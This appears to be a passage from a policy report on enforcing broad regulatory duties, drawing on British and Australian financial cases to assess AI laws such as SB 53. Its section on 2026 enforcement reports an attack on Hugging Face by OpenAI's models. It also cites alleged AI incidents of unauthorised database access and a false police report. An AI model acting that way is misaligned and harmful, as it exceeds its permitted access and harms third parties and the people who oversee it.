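The details of the review would help settle the argument, but they are secret. A classified process decides which models the order covers. A critic in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objected that most staff at AI companies lack the security clearance to find out how the system works. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release details about it.

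The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since developers could use published tests to train their models to produce the right results, and attackers might learn something useful. But that hardly justifies hiding how officials decide to delay a release, or how a company can challenge the decision.

None of this was enforcement of a broad safety duty, and the Commerce Department does not enforce SB 53 or the European AI Act. A developer could distrust Washington and still trust the AI Office in Brussels. But the withdrawal could still make companies more careful about what they tell any government, because nobody could use the model soon after someone reported a weakness in it. Mine managers in New South Wales reacted to prosecutions by saying less, and developers' lawyers may draw the same lesson.

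### Can a regime start without trust?

The Australian nursing-home scheme suggests that it can. The national government had just taken over inspection from the states, so inspectors and directors had no shared experience of the new system to build on. Yet in the Makkai and Braithwaite study, directors agreed on average with 28.5 of the 31 ratings from the first inspection. After the second, 84 per cent said that the inspectors had shown no bias against them, and 67 per cent said that the inspectors had always respected their rights. (Only 30 per cent thought it was easy to get a complaint heard, though about half had no view, probably because appeals were rare.)

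Under the scheme, neither side had to trust the other without evidence. The government had negotiated the standards beforehand. Inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, and the home had six weeks to object to the final report. Black's paradox therefore seems too strict. The two sides need enough goodwill to begin talking honestly, and after that each can judge the other by what it does.

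Building trust takes regular contact. Gunningham and Sinclair think trust may matter little where regulators and firms seldom meet and cannot form a lasting relationship. This may be true of California's Attorney General, who can sue developers but does not supervise them. The European AI Office and New York's new office should deal with developers more often, so they have more chances to earn trust and more to lose if they misuse what companies tell them.

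Regulators could start by saying how they will treat a company that reports its own mistake. For mines, Gunningham proposes basing the decision to prosecute on the risk involved, the company's record and how much it was to blame, rather than on whether anyone was hurt. If regulators published a similar policy for AI, a developer would know what it risked by reporting a near miss, and outsiders could check whether the regulator kept its word. People outside the federal government cannot make that check with a testing framework they are not allowed to read.

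## How much enforcement do broad principles need?

A regulator that promises leniency to firms that report their own mistakes must be willing to punish the firms that don't. Black describes an enforcement paradox with broad principles. The regime loses credibility if the regulator never enforces a principle, but if it punishes every slip, misreading a vague duty becomes too risky, so firms demand detailed rules and the principles stop mattering.

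In 1999 the FSA told investment banks to expect few cases based on the Principles alone. Black and colleagues record that by June 2006 John Tiner of the FSA was telling a conference that the regulator had dropped this position and meant to bring more such cases.

### Punish or persuade?

Supporters of deterrence argue that firms weigh costs and benefits, and that only tough, formal action will make calculating firms obey. If officials negotiate instead, breaches continue and offenders go unpunished. Howell Jackson found that the United States spent far more than Britain on enforcing financial rules, even allowing for the size of its markets. John Coffee used his figures to argue that heavy enforcement pays off for certain firms, judging by what it costs them to raise capital. (It did not spare the United States the 2008 crisis.)

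Supporters of cooperation reply that a long list of penalties shows what a regulator has done but doesn't show how many firms comply. Harsh treatment can make firms hostile to the whole regime, and they may then comply less. After prosecutions in New South Wales, mine managers showed this hostility, but it isn't clear that they complied less.

Most scholars now recommend negotiating first and then imposing heavier sanctions, an approach Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called the enforcement pyramid. Robert Baldwin adds that principles suit negotiation with well-intentioned, competent firms. With firms that are neither, a regulator should escalate quickly, and a bright-line rule helps because an official can simply point to it. Frontier AI developers don't fit neatly into either group, because they know a great deal but their intentions are hard to judge from outside.

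Survey research by Parker, an Australian law professor, and a co-author gives the mixture some support. Businesses that saw Australia's competition regulator as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Those that saw it as both strong and fair also had better attitudes to compliance. But only a minority saw the regulator as responsive in the way the theory recommends, so the pyramid may be hard to put into practice.

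### The compliance trap

A regulator can also lose its nerve because it lacks political support. In *The “Compliance” Trap* (2006), Christine Parker examined how the same Australian regulator pursued cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or divide up customers, between 1997 and 2003. The trap works like this:

1. Fines alone often fail to make businesses care about a law, so a skilful regulator also tells offenders that what they did was wrong.
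2. If politicians do not treat the conduct as seriously wrong, businesses find this message unfair and resent the stigma, which tends to make them less compliant in the long run.
3. Large businesses lobby to weaken the regulator.
4. To avoid the conflict, most regulators enforce the law softly, and it has little effect.

A regulator that brings routine cases without any moral message avoids the trap but gives up the chance to change what businesses believe. Parker thinks only politicians can remove the trap.

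Black suspects that principles make it worse. An inspector who says that fire doors must be a certain size leaves little to argue about. An inspector who says what "a safe system of work" requires needs the firm to accept the regulator's reading, and a firm with powerful friends may refuse. It can also complain that the regulator never objected before. Black adds that regulators need support from the media and their own senior managers, as well as from politicians. (Australian regulators' later reluctance to take banks to court over broad duties may be a related problem.)

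Several parts of the trap are visible in AI policy. Legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). According to *xAI v. Bonta* (Simpson, 2026), the AI company xAI sued California's Attorney General to stop him from enforcing a separate law on training data, and in April 2026 it sued Colorado's Attorney General over that state's AI Act. The White House also opposes many state AI laws.

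However, state attorneys general had become less timid by the middle of 2026. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, over a mass shooting and children's safety, among other things (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). The suit relied on product liability and deceptive trade practices. Most voters already believe that endangering children is wrong, but they may see an incomplete safety framework as a paperwork offence. If AI regulators fall into the trap, it will probably be in cases about incomplete frameworks.

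### The Citigroup bond trades

The Financial Services Authority's case against Citigroup, set out in its final notice of June 2005, shows what a regulator can achieve when no specific rule applies.

In July 2004 Citigroup was encouraging its London traders in European government bonds to take more risk and find new strategies. One of them saw an opportunity in MTS, an electronic platform on which banks traded these bonds. MTS required certain banks to post firm prices for set periods each day, so a trader could see billions of euros' worth of bids that other banks had to honour. Traders normally entered orders one at a time, but four of his colleagues adapted their software to accept a huge number of bids at once. They nicknamed the strategy "Dr Evil".

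They used it on the morning of 2 August:

1. From 9:12 they bought 66,214 futures contracts on a German exchange. Bond prices closely follow futures prices, and both rose.
2. Shortly before 10:29 they sent 188 sell orders to MTS in 18 seconds. They sold about €11.3 billion of bonds there, close to what the whole platform traded in an average day, and more on other markets, for a total of €12.9 billion.
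3. They had needed to sell only €8 to €9 billion. They had wrongly assumed that many orders would fail, and when confirmations were slow to arrive they ran part of the program again. This left them €3.8 billion short, so within an hour they bought that amount back at lower prices.

Citigroup made a profit of £9.96 million. Within ten minutes, the bids and offers available in the 119 bonds it had targeted fell from about €12.4 billion to €195 million, and some banks withdrew their prices for up to three days. MTS responded two days later with an emergency limit on how much anyone could trade in two minutes, which it removed in September. This bright-line rule might have stopped the trades if it had already been in place.

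The FSA found that Citigroup had breached two Principles. Under Principle 2, which requires "due skill, care and diligence", it found that the bank had not properly considered how the trades would affect MTS, had run tests that could not show what would happen at full scale, and had set no clear limit on the trades' size. Under Principle 3, which Nationwide later breached, the FSA objected that nobody had consulted the compliance, legal or independent risk staff. A senior manager had approved a position of about 25,000 to 40,000 contracts, but the traders built one equivalent to about 55,000.

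The FSA took away the £9.96 million profit and added a £4 million penalty. It called the bank careless but not reckless, gave it credit for cooperating and took no action against individuals.

The decision left open whether the trades would have been acceptable with proper supervision. When GlobalCapital asked this for *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine*, an FSA spokesperson would only repeat that the bank had been careless. A senior Citigroup executive insisted in the same article that the bank had broken no rules. The FSA had not accused it of manipulating the market, and German prosecutors found no criminal offence. Varma was harsher in *FSA Fine on Citigroup is total nonsense*, arguing that the FSA had punished the bank without having to prove any serious charge.

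Varma has a point about the charge, since carelessness is less serious than manipulation and presumably easier to prove. But it was fair to call the bank careless, because it sold almost a normal day's volume in seconds without asking anyone outside the trading business whether this was wise. The decision's main weakness is that other banks could learn from it to get approval before an unusual trade, but not which trades to refuse.

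### Protecting firms that tried to comply

Some protection for firms already existed. The FSA had to show that a firm was at fault, and customers could not sue over a breach of a Principle. In 2007 the FSA also proposed to ask whether a reasonable firm that had thought about the question would have realised the risks. Black and colleagues doubted that this would give firms enough confidence to try different ways of complying, and discussed some stronger safeguards:

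- A due-diligence defence would protect firms that had made a proper effort to comply, and so give managers a reason to invest in good internal controls.
- The regulator could accept any reading within a range of reasonable interpretations, even if it preferred a different one.
- People who understood the firm's business could help to judge its case, alongside independent members.
- The regulator could adjust its penalties, choose cases more carefully and review investigations more often to decide whether to drop them.

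None of these would obviously have saved Citigroup, which had skipped the steps that would count towards a due-diligence defence. A bank whose compliance department had reviewed and approved the same trades would have had a much better case. That is an attraction of the defence but also a drawback, because a firm might obtain internal approvals and still disrupt the market.

SB 53 excuses false statements about catastrophic risk that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Extending a similar defence to breaches of a safety framework would be riskier. The FSA wrote its Principles, so it was partly responsible if they were unclear, but a developer writes its own framework, and accepting every reasonable reading would reward it for writing vaguely. It might be better to protect honest technical misjudgements but interpret ambiguous promises against the company that drafted them, as courts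 often do with contracts.

### When is breaking a rule a bad bargain?

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, whom Black and colleagues cite, treated law-breaking as a calculation. In its simplest form, a penalty deters a firm when

*p × S > G*

where *p* is the chance of a sanction, *S* is what the sanction would cost the firm, and *G* is what the firm gains by breaking the rule. If a breach would earn £10 million and the penalty is £20 million, the firm needs to believe that the chance of paying it is more than half.

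In the Citigroup case, *G* was £9.96 million and *S* was £13.96 million, so the chance of a sanction had to exceed 71 per cent for the trades to lose money on average. The £4 million alone would not have deterred the trades even if punishment had been certain.

This leaves out the cost of several foreign investigations, and the embarrassment. But the Birmingham Post noted that Citigroup had earned $17 billion the year before, so the whole penalty equalled about 13 hours of profit. In 2024 the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, fined the same Citigroup company £27.8 million after poor controls had let through more than a billion pounds of erroneous orders. The FCA (2024) reported that a second regulator fined it £33.9 million. The breaches again included one of Principle 2. The first fine evidently did not stop the problem from recurring, though two incidents almost twenty years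 apart do not prove that it was too small.

The deterrence formula assumes that people weigh the likelihood and severity of punishment before they act. The Citigroup traders had not worked out what effect their trades would have, so they might not have considered a larger fine either, although it could have led their managers to watch them more closely. Nursing-home directors in Australia also showed no clear response to how likely or severe they expected punishment to be.

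The formula compares the penalty with the firm's gain and leaves out other people's losses, which is a problem when those losses could be catastrophic. A penalty that makes a breach unprofitable on average may still not deter a desperate or overconfident company, and one such company could cause a disaster. A fine imposed afterward can't bring back the dead or recover more than the company owns.

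This is a reason to punish the missing safeguard instead of waiting for the harm. SB 53 does this by making it a violation for a large developer not to follow its own framework. But a skipped test inside a company is much harder to notice than a disaster, so the chance of detection, *p*, is lower and the penalty, *S*, has to be higher to compensate.

### Eight minutes of revenue

SB 53's penalties are tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. The table compares the maximum penalties with that figure.

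| Law | Maximum penalty | Time for Anthropic to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| California's unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | About one second |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days, if annual turnover were four times the quarter's |

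Suppose that a safety test would delay a new model by a week, and that the model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 1 per cent. (Both numbers are invented.) Skipping the test would bring in about $13 million. Under SB 53, the penalty for one violation would be less than a tenth of that, so the company would still profit even if it were certain to be fined. The maximum European fine would be about $2 billion, so a less than 1 per cent chance of having to pay it would be enough to deter the company.

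The example exaggerates the gain because revenue is not profit and some customers would buy a week later. It also exaggerates the European fine. The Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, and the act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which is much lower for a company growing this fast. Neither correction comes close to closing the gap with SB 53.

The maximum fine under SB 53 depends on how many violations a court counts. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February 2026, Nolan reported that the company could face millions of dollars in fines. At a maximum of $1 million per violation, that would take at least two violations. For a month-long breach, the maximum would be $30 million if a court counted each day as a separate violation, but $1 million if it treated the whole month as one decision.

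How violations are counted matters even more under the unfair competition law, which allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each one. A court that found a million violations, perhaps one for each customer a company had misled, could in theory impose $2.5 billion, more than the European maximum in the example. A judge may well refuse to count that way when the harm came from a single lapse in the laboratory, and the uncertainty gives both sides a reason to settle.

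An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could cost a developer far more than SB 53's penalties. In the example, a week's delay costs $13 million whether the developer chooses it or a judge imposes it. Unlike a fine, an injunction can also prevent irreparable harm. But someone has to convince a judge before the disaster, and the judge has to describe the required safeguards precisely enough for the company to follow.

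Reputational damage also adds to *S*. Black and colleagues found that financial firms considered it particularly damaging to be publicly found in breach of a Principle. AI developers may also worry about losing customers or staff, but a business that depends on the most capable model might not leave over a breach of a safety framework. Bad publicity could hurt developers more by encouraging legislators to pass stricter laws.

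### What have enforcers done so far?

Most of the public enforcement in 2026 followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models:

- In August, California's Attorney General announced a formal investigation of the attack. At the end of September he served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on OpenAI (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). His department said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly.
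- In November, four nonprofit groups brought a private case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other alleged incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want an injunction.
- In mid-November the Attorney General sued OpenAI. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law and a statute on public nuisance.

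Neither title page cites SB 53, but the act could still play a role because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes. The Midas Project's February complaint was an accusation by a campaign group, not an official action.

New York's and Illinois's acts take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody could have brought a case under either as of 5 December 2026. The European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 under the EU's AI Act as adopted, only four months earlier.

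California's choice of law resembles the FSA's in the Citigroup case. SB 53, the specific law, did not cover the attack, as Pho reported, so the Attorney General relied on older and broader duties. The word "unfair" is as vague as anything in the FSA's Principles. OpenAI may reply, as Citigroup did, that it broke no specific rule, and a judge will have to decide whether that matters.

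## Why did Australian regulators so rarely take banks to court over broad duties?

For years Australian banks had a duty as broad as any of the FSA's Principles but faced no penalty for breaking it. Like every licensed financial firm, they had to provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". When large banks misbehaved, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices how financial firms treat their customers, usually negotiated with them. A public inquiry condemned this habit in 2018, and Parliament attached penalties to the duty the next year. Courts have since fined firms under it, but often the firm had already admitted the breach, so nobody argued about what the duty meant. (All sums in this section are in Australian dollars.)

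### A duty with no penalty

The duty to provide services "efficiently, honestly and fairly" is in section 912A of the Corporations Act, and a separate credit act imposes it on licensed lenders. Kenneth Hayne, a retired High Court judge, examined both when he led the Royal Commission into misconduct in the financial industry. *Final Report* (Hayne, 2019) bases its recommendations on six norms. Firms should obey the law, not mislead people, act fairly, provide services that are fit for purpose, use reasonable care and skill, and serve the best interests of anyone they act for. Hayne thought that the words of the duty, properly understood, already covered all six.

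But until March 2019 the duty was only a condition of a firm's licence. ASIC could enforce it by threatening to withdraw the licence. That might deter a small firm of advisers, but nobody would have expected ASIC to close a bank with millions of customers over unfair fees. For a large bank, the sanction *S* in the deterrence formula *p × S > G* was therefore close to zero.

ASIC had other laws it could use. Dishonest conduct in financial services was a crime, and separate provisions dealt with misleading and unconscionable conduct. By November 2018, 72 provisions of the Corporations Act carried civil penalties, which are fines a court imposes without a criminal conviction.

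### Fees for no service

Banks and advice firms charged many customers, including some who had died, ongoing fees for financial advice they never received. Hayne wrote in his interim report that he could see no explanation for charging them except greed, according to SBS's *Key points in banking RC interim report*.

ASIC knew about the problem for years before it sued anybody:

- In April 2015 it announced that it was investigating "multiple instances" of such fees.
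- In October 2016 it published a report on them.
- In April 2018 it accepted enforceable undertakings, which are promises that a court can enforce, from ANZ and the Commonwealth Bank. The Royal Commission was due to hear its first evidence on the fees a few days later.
- In September 2018 it began a civil penalty case against two companies, MLC Nominees and NULIS Nominees.

By 30 June 2018 the firms had paid or offered about $260 million in compensation and expected to pay at least another $105 million, according to ASIC data in Digital Finance Analytics' *Time, money and ASIC 'impeded' APRA*. The Commonwealth Bank had the largest share, at $143 million. Westpac had not yet estimated what it still owed. Nine months later, The New Daily (2019) reported that ANZ had given no date for finishing the work. The Commonwealth Bank had completed its reviews and was about to start another, but for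 several divisions it would look back fewer than the seven years ASIC recommended.

Compensation matters to customers but does little to deter a firm. If a firm that overcharges only has to give the money back, *S* roughly equals *G*. The firm then breaks even if ASIC catches it every time, and makes a profit if ASIC ever misses it. Hayne similarly distinguished paying compensation from being held to account.

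He also found evidence that some firms may have kept charging the fees until his Commission examined them in public. He took the firms' long negotiations with ASIC over how to repay customers as a sign that they did not accept they had done wrong. He thought a court ruling against them would have made this attitude harder to maintain. Nobody can test that, but three years of investigation and negotiation had evidently not settled the matter.

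### Lawsuits for small firms, deals for banks

ASIC began 1,102 proceedings between January 2008 and May 2018, according to figures from the interim report given in *ASIC may just be the best deal maker in town* (Mitchell, 2018). Of these, 587 were administrative steps, such as banning an adviser, that ASIC could take without going to court. The rest were 238 criminal and 277 civil cases. Only ten of the proceedings were against major banks. ASIC also accepted 194 enforceable undertakings.

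ASIC objected that it went to court twice as often as it accepted undertakings (Hastie (2018), in *ASIC concedes it doesn’t know how to deter misconduct*). Hayne's figures support this, with 515 court cases and 194 undertakings. But the pattern was reversed for the major banks. ASIC had brought ten civil cases against them, accepted 13 undertakings from them and issued them 45 infringement notices.

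A firm that receives an infringement notice can pay a set amount without admitting anything, and ASIC can't then sue it over the same breach. All the notices that ASIC issued to the major banks in ten years came to less than $1.3 million. The Commonwealth Bank alone made a profit of $9.93 billion in the year to June 2017, or about $1.3 million every 70 minutes.

The undertakings were also lenient. A firm typically admitted only that ASIC had reasonable "concerns" about its conduct (The New Daily, 2018). Some undertakings included a payment to benefit the community, but Hayne found this far smaller than the penalty ASIC could have sought (Money Management, *Regulators failed to stop misconduct*). In ten years, ASIC had acted only twice against a firm that broke an undertaking (East & Partners, *ASIC under fire at Royal Commission*, 2018).

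Hayne concluded that ASIC's first question about misconduct seemed to be how to resolve it by agreement. ASIC denied this, but it accepted that the question would be the wrong place to start. (The other main regulator, APRA, which watches over the financial soundness of banks and insurers, never went to court at all, according to Hayne's interim report.)

### Why did ASIC negotiate?

The simplest explanation is that breaching the broad duties carried no penalty. In the speech *ASIC's approach to enforcement after the Royal Commission*, ASIC commissioner Hughes (2019) said that many of the cases ASIC had settled with undertakings and refunds involved breaches of section 912A. Suing over the duty in those cases might have produced only a court declaration that the bank had breached it, with no fine, whereas an agreement at least got some customers their money back.

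But ASIC also neglected laws it could have used. One of them forbids a firm to take payment for a financial service it does not intend to supply, which seems to describe some of the fees for no service. Hastie reports that by the end of May 2018 ASIC had never brought a case under this law, or asked prosecutors to. Another law gave firms ten days to report significant breaches. ASIC believed that firms frequently missed this deadline, yet by April 2018 it had never taken a firm to court for missing it.

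The vagueness of the duty is also hard to blame for the lack of court action in these examples. A ten-day deadline is a bright-line rule, and charging people for nothing is unfair by any definition. Hayne accepted that there would be borderline cases, but compared them to arguments about which side of a post a fence wire should run. He wrote that such arguments should not distract from the size of the field inside the fence.

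Money was a more serious constraint. ASIC administered eleven acts, and it told the Commission that more litigation would affect its resources, according to MinterEllison's *Additional powers (and funding) for ASIC rather than a narrower remit*. Hayne did not think a shortage of money justified trying to settle everything by agreement. Negotiation also costs money, and the public loses more if it does not deter other firms.

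ASIC's later record gives Hayne some support. In the year to June 2019 it increased its investigations by 20 per cent, and those involving the six largest financial firms by 51 per cent. It had yet to receive most of the $404 million, spread over four years, that the government gave it after the Royal Commission. But Monash Lens' *The problem with Australia's banks is one of too much law* (2018) mentions an extra $70 million in August 2018, so ASIC did not fund the increase entirely from its old budget. Opening an investigation is also much cheaper than taking a bank to trial.

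ASIC may have been afraid of losing. ASIC (2018) reported success in 99 per cent of the 111 civil cases it completed in 2017–18, and in 91 per cent of the 78 it completed the year before. A regulator with that record is probably not bringing many doubtful cases, though some of the wins may have been agreed in advance. ASIC's chair, James Shipton, seemed to admit this caution when he told the Commission that ASIC would take more risks and be "more adventurous in pushing points of law".

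The rules for government lawyers did not require such caution. An agency needs written advice that it has reasonable grounds to sue, but Hayne pointed out that such grounds can exist even when the result is uncertain, for example if a case would clarify the law. That is a good reason to test a broad duty in court, since even a defeat can clarify what the duty requires.

Critics also thought ASIC was too close to the big banks. Hayne warned that a regulator that always prefers to negotiate is vulnerable to capture, and reminded ASIC that banks were not its "clients". ASIC had sometimes given firms longer to adopt new consumer protections than the legislation allowed. This looks like deference, but it does not show why ASIC deferred.

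The figures don't show whether ASIC rarely sued big banks because it was close to them or because it was cautious. A major bank deals with its regulator constantly, and it can afford a longer and more expensive fight than the director of a failed small company. Either would lead ASIC to sue small firms and negotiate with big ones, as would the political pressure in Parker's compliance trap. The law's own contribution is clearer. The lack of a penalty largely explains why ASIC did not sue banks under section 912A, and the duty's vagueness explains little. Neither explains why ASIC also left clear rules unenforced.

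ASIC told the Commission that there was a "dearth of knowledge and research" about what deters misconduct in finance. The admission was reasonable, but it was an odd defence of negotiation, since research was also lacking on whether negotiation deters misconduct.

### Too many wires in the fence

Hayne thought the law had become too complicated as well as too weakly enforced. The Corporations Act had grown by 178 per cent since 1981. His Commission needed 114 pages just to introduce the law on giving financial advice and selling financial products.

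He blamed some of this on drafters who tried to cover every imaginable case. He compared the result to a fence with so many wires strung between the posts that the wires crossed and still left gaps. Firms, he said, then obeyed the wording of the law instead of its intent.

Lobbyists had also asked for more detail. The Treasury told the Commission that some laws had started with principles and had prescriptive rules added later. Hayne accepted that firms sometimes had good reasons to want more certainty, and that regulations could often provide it without changing the main act. But he suspected that some requests for "safe harbours" were attempts to make the regulator responsible for working out what firms should do, so that firms would have little more to do than tick boxes. Black and colleagues had been more sympathetic to firms that wanted something definite to rely on.

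He recommended that Parliament remove exceptions to general norms as far as possible, and that each set of detailed rules state which norm it serves. The rules on advisers' commissions, for example, could state that they give effect to the duty to act in a client's best interests. A court could then use that norm to settle a dispute about what a rule meant. Braithwaite's proposal for tax law goes further, because the principle would override the rule.

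Hayne, citing Black's Sydney lecture, warned that debates about whether to call the rewritten law "principles-based" are no help if they turn into disputes over definitions. He also expected the rewriting to take a long time and said his other reforms should not wait for it.

A simpler law would probably have helped firms more than it helped ASIC. The provisions that ASIC had never used were not especially complicated, and clearer drafting would not have made it more willing to use them.

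### "Why not litigate?"

In October 2018, soon after the interim report, ASIC adopted a new question for its staff: "Why not litigate?" Hughes insisted that ASIC would not sue everyone, though many people took the question to mean that. ASIC would ask it only once it was satisfied that a breach was more likely than not and that pursuing the case was in the public interest. Even then, it could decide not to sue, but it would need a reason.

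Hayne considered going further by taking civil penalty cases away from ASIC and giving them to a specialist agency. ASIC would investigate, and lawyers who had no regular contact with the banks would decide whether to sue. He chose to give ASIC time to improve, and recommended that it keep its enforcement staff as separate as possible from colleagues who dealt with firms in other ways. ASIC set up an Office of Enforcement to do this.

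He also recommended that ASIC rarely use infringement notices for laws that require an evaluative judgement, as broad duties do. ASIC can use a notice to deal with a late form, but somebody has to hear both sides to decide whether a firm acted fairly.

The new penalties applied to conduct from 13 March 2019. A breach of section 912A could now lead to a civil penalty, and the maximum civil penalties rose to $1.05 million for an individual and $525 million for a company. Courts could also take away any profit a firm made from a breach. Hughes said that fining a company mainly hurts its shareholders, so ASIC would try to pursue the responsible managers too.

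By the end of July 2019, ASIC had 88 investigations and 17 court actions under way in the programme that followed the Royal Commission, and 86 of these concerned the major banks, the financial company AMP or their subsidiaries (ASIC (2019)).

ASIC soon lost two cases about broad standards. It first argued that a trader named Kobelt had acted unconscionably in giving credit to customers, most of them Aboriginal people in remote South Australia. The High Court disagreed by four judges to three, and ASIC planned to work with the government on other ways to protect those customers. In August 2019, Justice Perram of the Federal Court dismissed ASIC's case that Westpac had broken the law on responsible lending. Hughes said that these were not the results ASIC wanted, but that testing unclear law was part of its job.

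The two losses do not show that the new policy had failed, because a regulator that sues only when it is sure of winning leaves firms to guess about everything else. But the losses clarified the law in the firms' favour, and a regulator may have less power to negotiate after such a ruling than while the law was uncertain.

Some academics objected that the policy would clog the courts, enrich lawyers and make firms more guarded with ASIC (University of Sydney, 2019). Mine managers in New South Wales had become more guarded in response to prosecutions. ASIC replied that firms have to report significant breaches, so refusing to cooperate would be illegal as well as unwise.

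Early figures supported ASIC's position. Financial services firms sent it over 50 per cent more breach reports than in the previous year, and 99 per cent more than two years before. But firms did not get faster at finding and reporting breaches. An earlier ASIC study had found that major banks took more than four and a half years on average to identify a possible breach, and another 150 days to investigate it before telling ASIC. Hughes also wondered whether firms were just reporting old breaches after the Royal Commission, in which case the increase might not last.

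### Has litigation made the duty clearer?

ASIC later won far larger penalties. In the year to June 2026, it obtained a record $830 million in civil penalties and $644 million in refunds for customers (Martin (2026), in *ASIC posts record $830m in penalties in strongest enforcement year yet*). A single case about contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements, brought penalties of $300.2 million (Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court sets $300.2m penalties in contracts-for-difference case*). The yearly totals cover every law ASIC enforces, so they do not show how much it used the broad duty. The higher penalties, the extra money and the new attitude to litigation also came within about a year of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

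Judges have disagreed about how to read the duty to act "efficiently, honestly and fairly". Herbert Smith Freehills' *The fairness doctrine* (2020) describes the traditional view, set out in a 2012 case against Camelot Derivatives, that the three words form one combined standard. In a later case against Westpac Securities, Justice O'Bryan suggested giving "fairly" its ordinary meaning, which includes even-handedness and reasonableness. Justice Beach then returned to the combined reading in a case against AGM Markets. The choice could matter to a firm that is honest and efficient but treats its customers unfairly.

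"Efficiently" and "honestly" are now fairly well understood. According to Mallesons' *How the general efficiently, honestly and fairly obligation has adapted*, a firm is inefficient if its performance falls below the reasonable standard the public is entitled to expect. It can fail the honesty test through conduct that is morally wrong by commercial standards, even if it broke no criminal law and did not intend to do wrong. But the courts have not tried to define "fairly" at any length.

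Courts have recently said more about which failures the duty covers. In February 2026, in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited*, Justice Derrington (2026) ordered FIIG to pay $2.5 million and accept a compliance programme under an independent expert, after the firm failed to protect its systems properly and suffered a cyberattack. Lawyers Weekly's *$2.5m FIIG penalty* (2026) calls this the first civil penalty for poor cybersecurity under the general duties. In 2022 the court found that another firm, RI Advice, had breached these duties in a similar way, but it imposed no penalty.

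The FIIG judgment shows compliance officers that weak cybersecurity can breach the duty in section 912A to be efficient, honest and fair, even though the section does not mention hackers. Likewise, the FSA's Principle 3 did not mention laptops. The judgment is less useful for working out what security would have been good enough, because FIIG admitted the breach and agreed the penalty with ASIC.

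The same difficulty affects other cases. In August 2026 the wealth manager Netwealth admitted breaching the duty in how it ran a superannuation (pension) fund. It agreed with ASIC on what the court should declare, and ASIC did not ask for a penalty (McEvoy (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Netwealth Investments Limited*). A judge still has to be satisfied that such an agreement is appropriate, but no one argues in court for a narrower reading of the duty. Black and colleagues had the same worry about the FSA's settlements.

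Cases settled by agreement can also leave the facts unclear. When the Federal Court accepted a $35 million penalty against HSBC in June 2026 for failing to protect customers from scammers, Justice Bennett noted that there was no direct evidence of how much senior managers had known, or for how long (Neilson (2026), in *Court accepts HSBC’s ‘sincere’ apology for scam failures despite evidence gaps*). Other banks could learn from the case how large a penalty such a failure might bring, but not much about who should have prevented it.

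The duty has been easier to apply alongside a precise rule. Mercer Super, a superannuation company, repeatedly failed to tell ASIC within the 30 days the law allowed about investigations into serious problems, including charging insurance premiums to members who had died. In June 2026, Justice Button declared in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Mercer Superannuation (Australia) Limited* that Mercer had broken the reporting rules and that its poor systems for following them also breached section 912A.

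According to Bright Law's *Case note*, $5.3 million of Mercer's $10.3 million penalty was for fifteen breaches of the reporting rules, and about $4.1 million was for breaching the broad duty. The reporting deadline made individual failures easy to count, and the broad duty let the court also penalise the faulty system that caused them. This is close to the combination of principles and precise rules that Black recommended for the FSA.

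Mercer's case also involved a kind of rule that ASIC had never taken anyone to court over before the Royal Commission. Firms now have good evidence that ASIC will enforce a reporting deadline, and that they can breach the broad duty by neglecting their systems. But they won't find out what "fairly" requires in a close case until a firm refuses to settle and both it and ASIC risk a result like Kobelt's, which was decided by one judge's vote.

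## Did outcomes-based duties make British financial firms treat customers better?

Britain's regulators have twice tried to hold financial firms to results instead of procedures. They could fine firms from the start, whereas Australia's broad duty carried no penalty for years. The first attempt, Treating Customers Fairly, got large firms to measure their own performance but did not stop the country's costliest mis-selling scandal. The second, the Consumer Duty, has been in force since July 2023. The regulator credits it with refunds and lower prices, but nobody has yet shown that it has left customers as a whole better off.

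### Six outcomes and three deadlines

The FSA announced Treating Customers Fairly in June 2001, after a series of mis-selling scandals, and at first meant to write new rules. In July 2004 it relaunched the programme around Principle 6, which tells firms to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. The FSA's *Treating customers fairly* (2006) then listed six outcomes it wanted:

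1. Customers can be confident that fair treatment is central to the firm's culture.
2. Products meet the needs of an identified group of customers, and firms aim them at that group.
3. Customers get clear information before, during and after a sale.
4. Any advice suits the customer's circumstances.
5. Products and service live up to what the firm led customers to expect.
6. Customers can switch, claim or complain without unreasonable barriers.

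The same paper said that the FSA did not expect to make new rules. It would rely instead on case studies, examples of good and poor practice, and a deadline, which was followed by two more.

| Deadline | What a firm had to show | Firms that met it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | It was making changes in a substantial part of its business | 93% of major retail firms, 87% of medium-sized ones, 74% of the wholesale firms concerned and 41% of small firms |
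| March 2008 | It could measure whether it treated customers fairly | 13% of the 96 larger firms that the FSA assessed |
| December 2008 | It was consistently treating customers fairly | No figure published |

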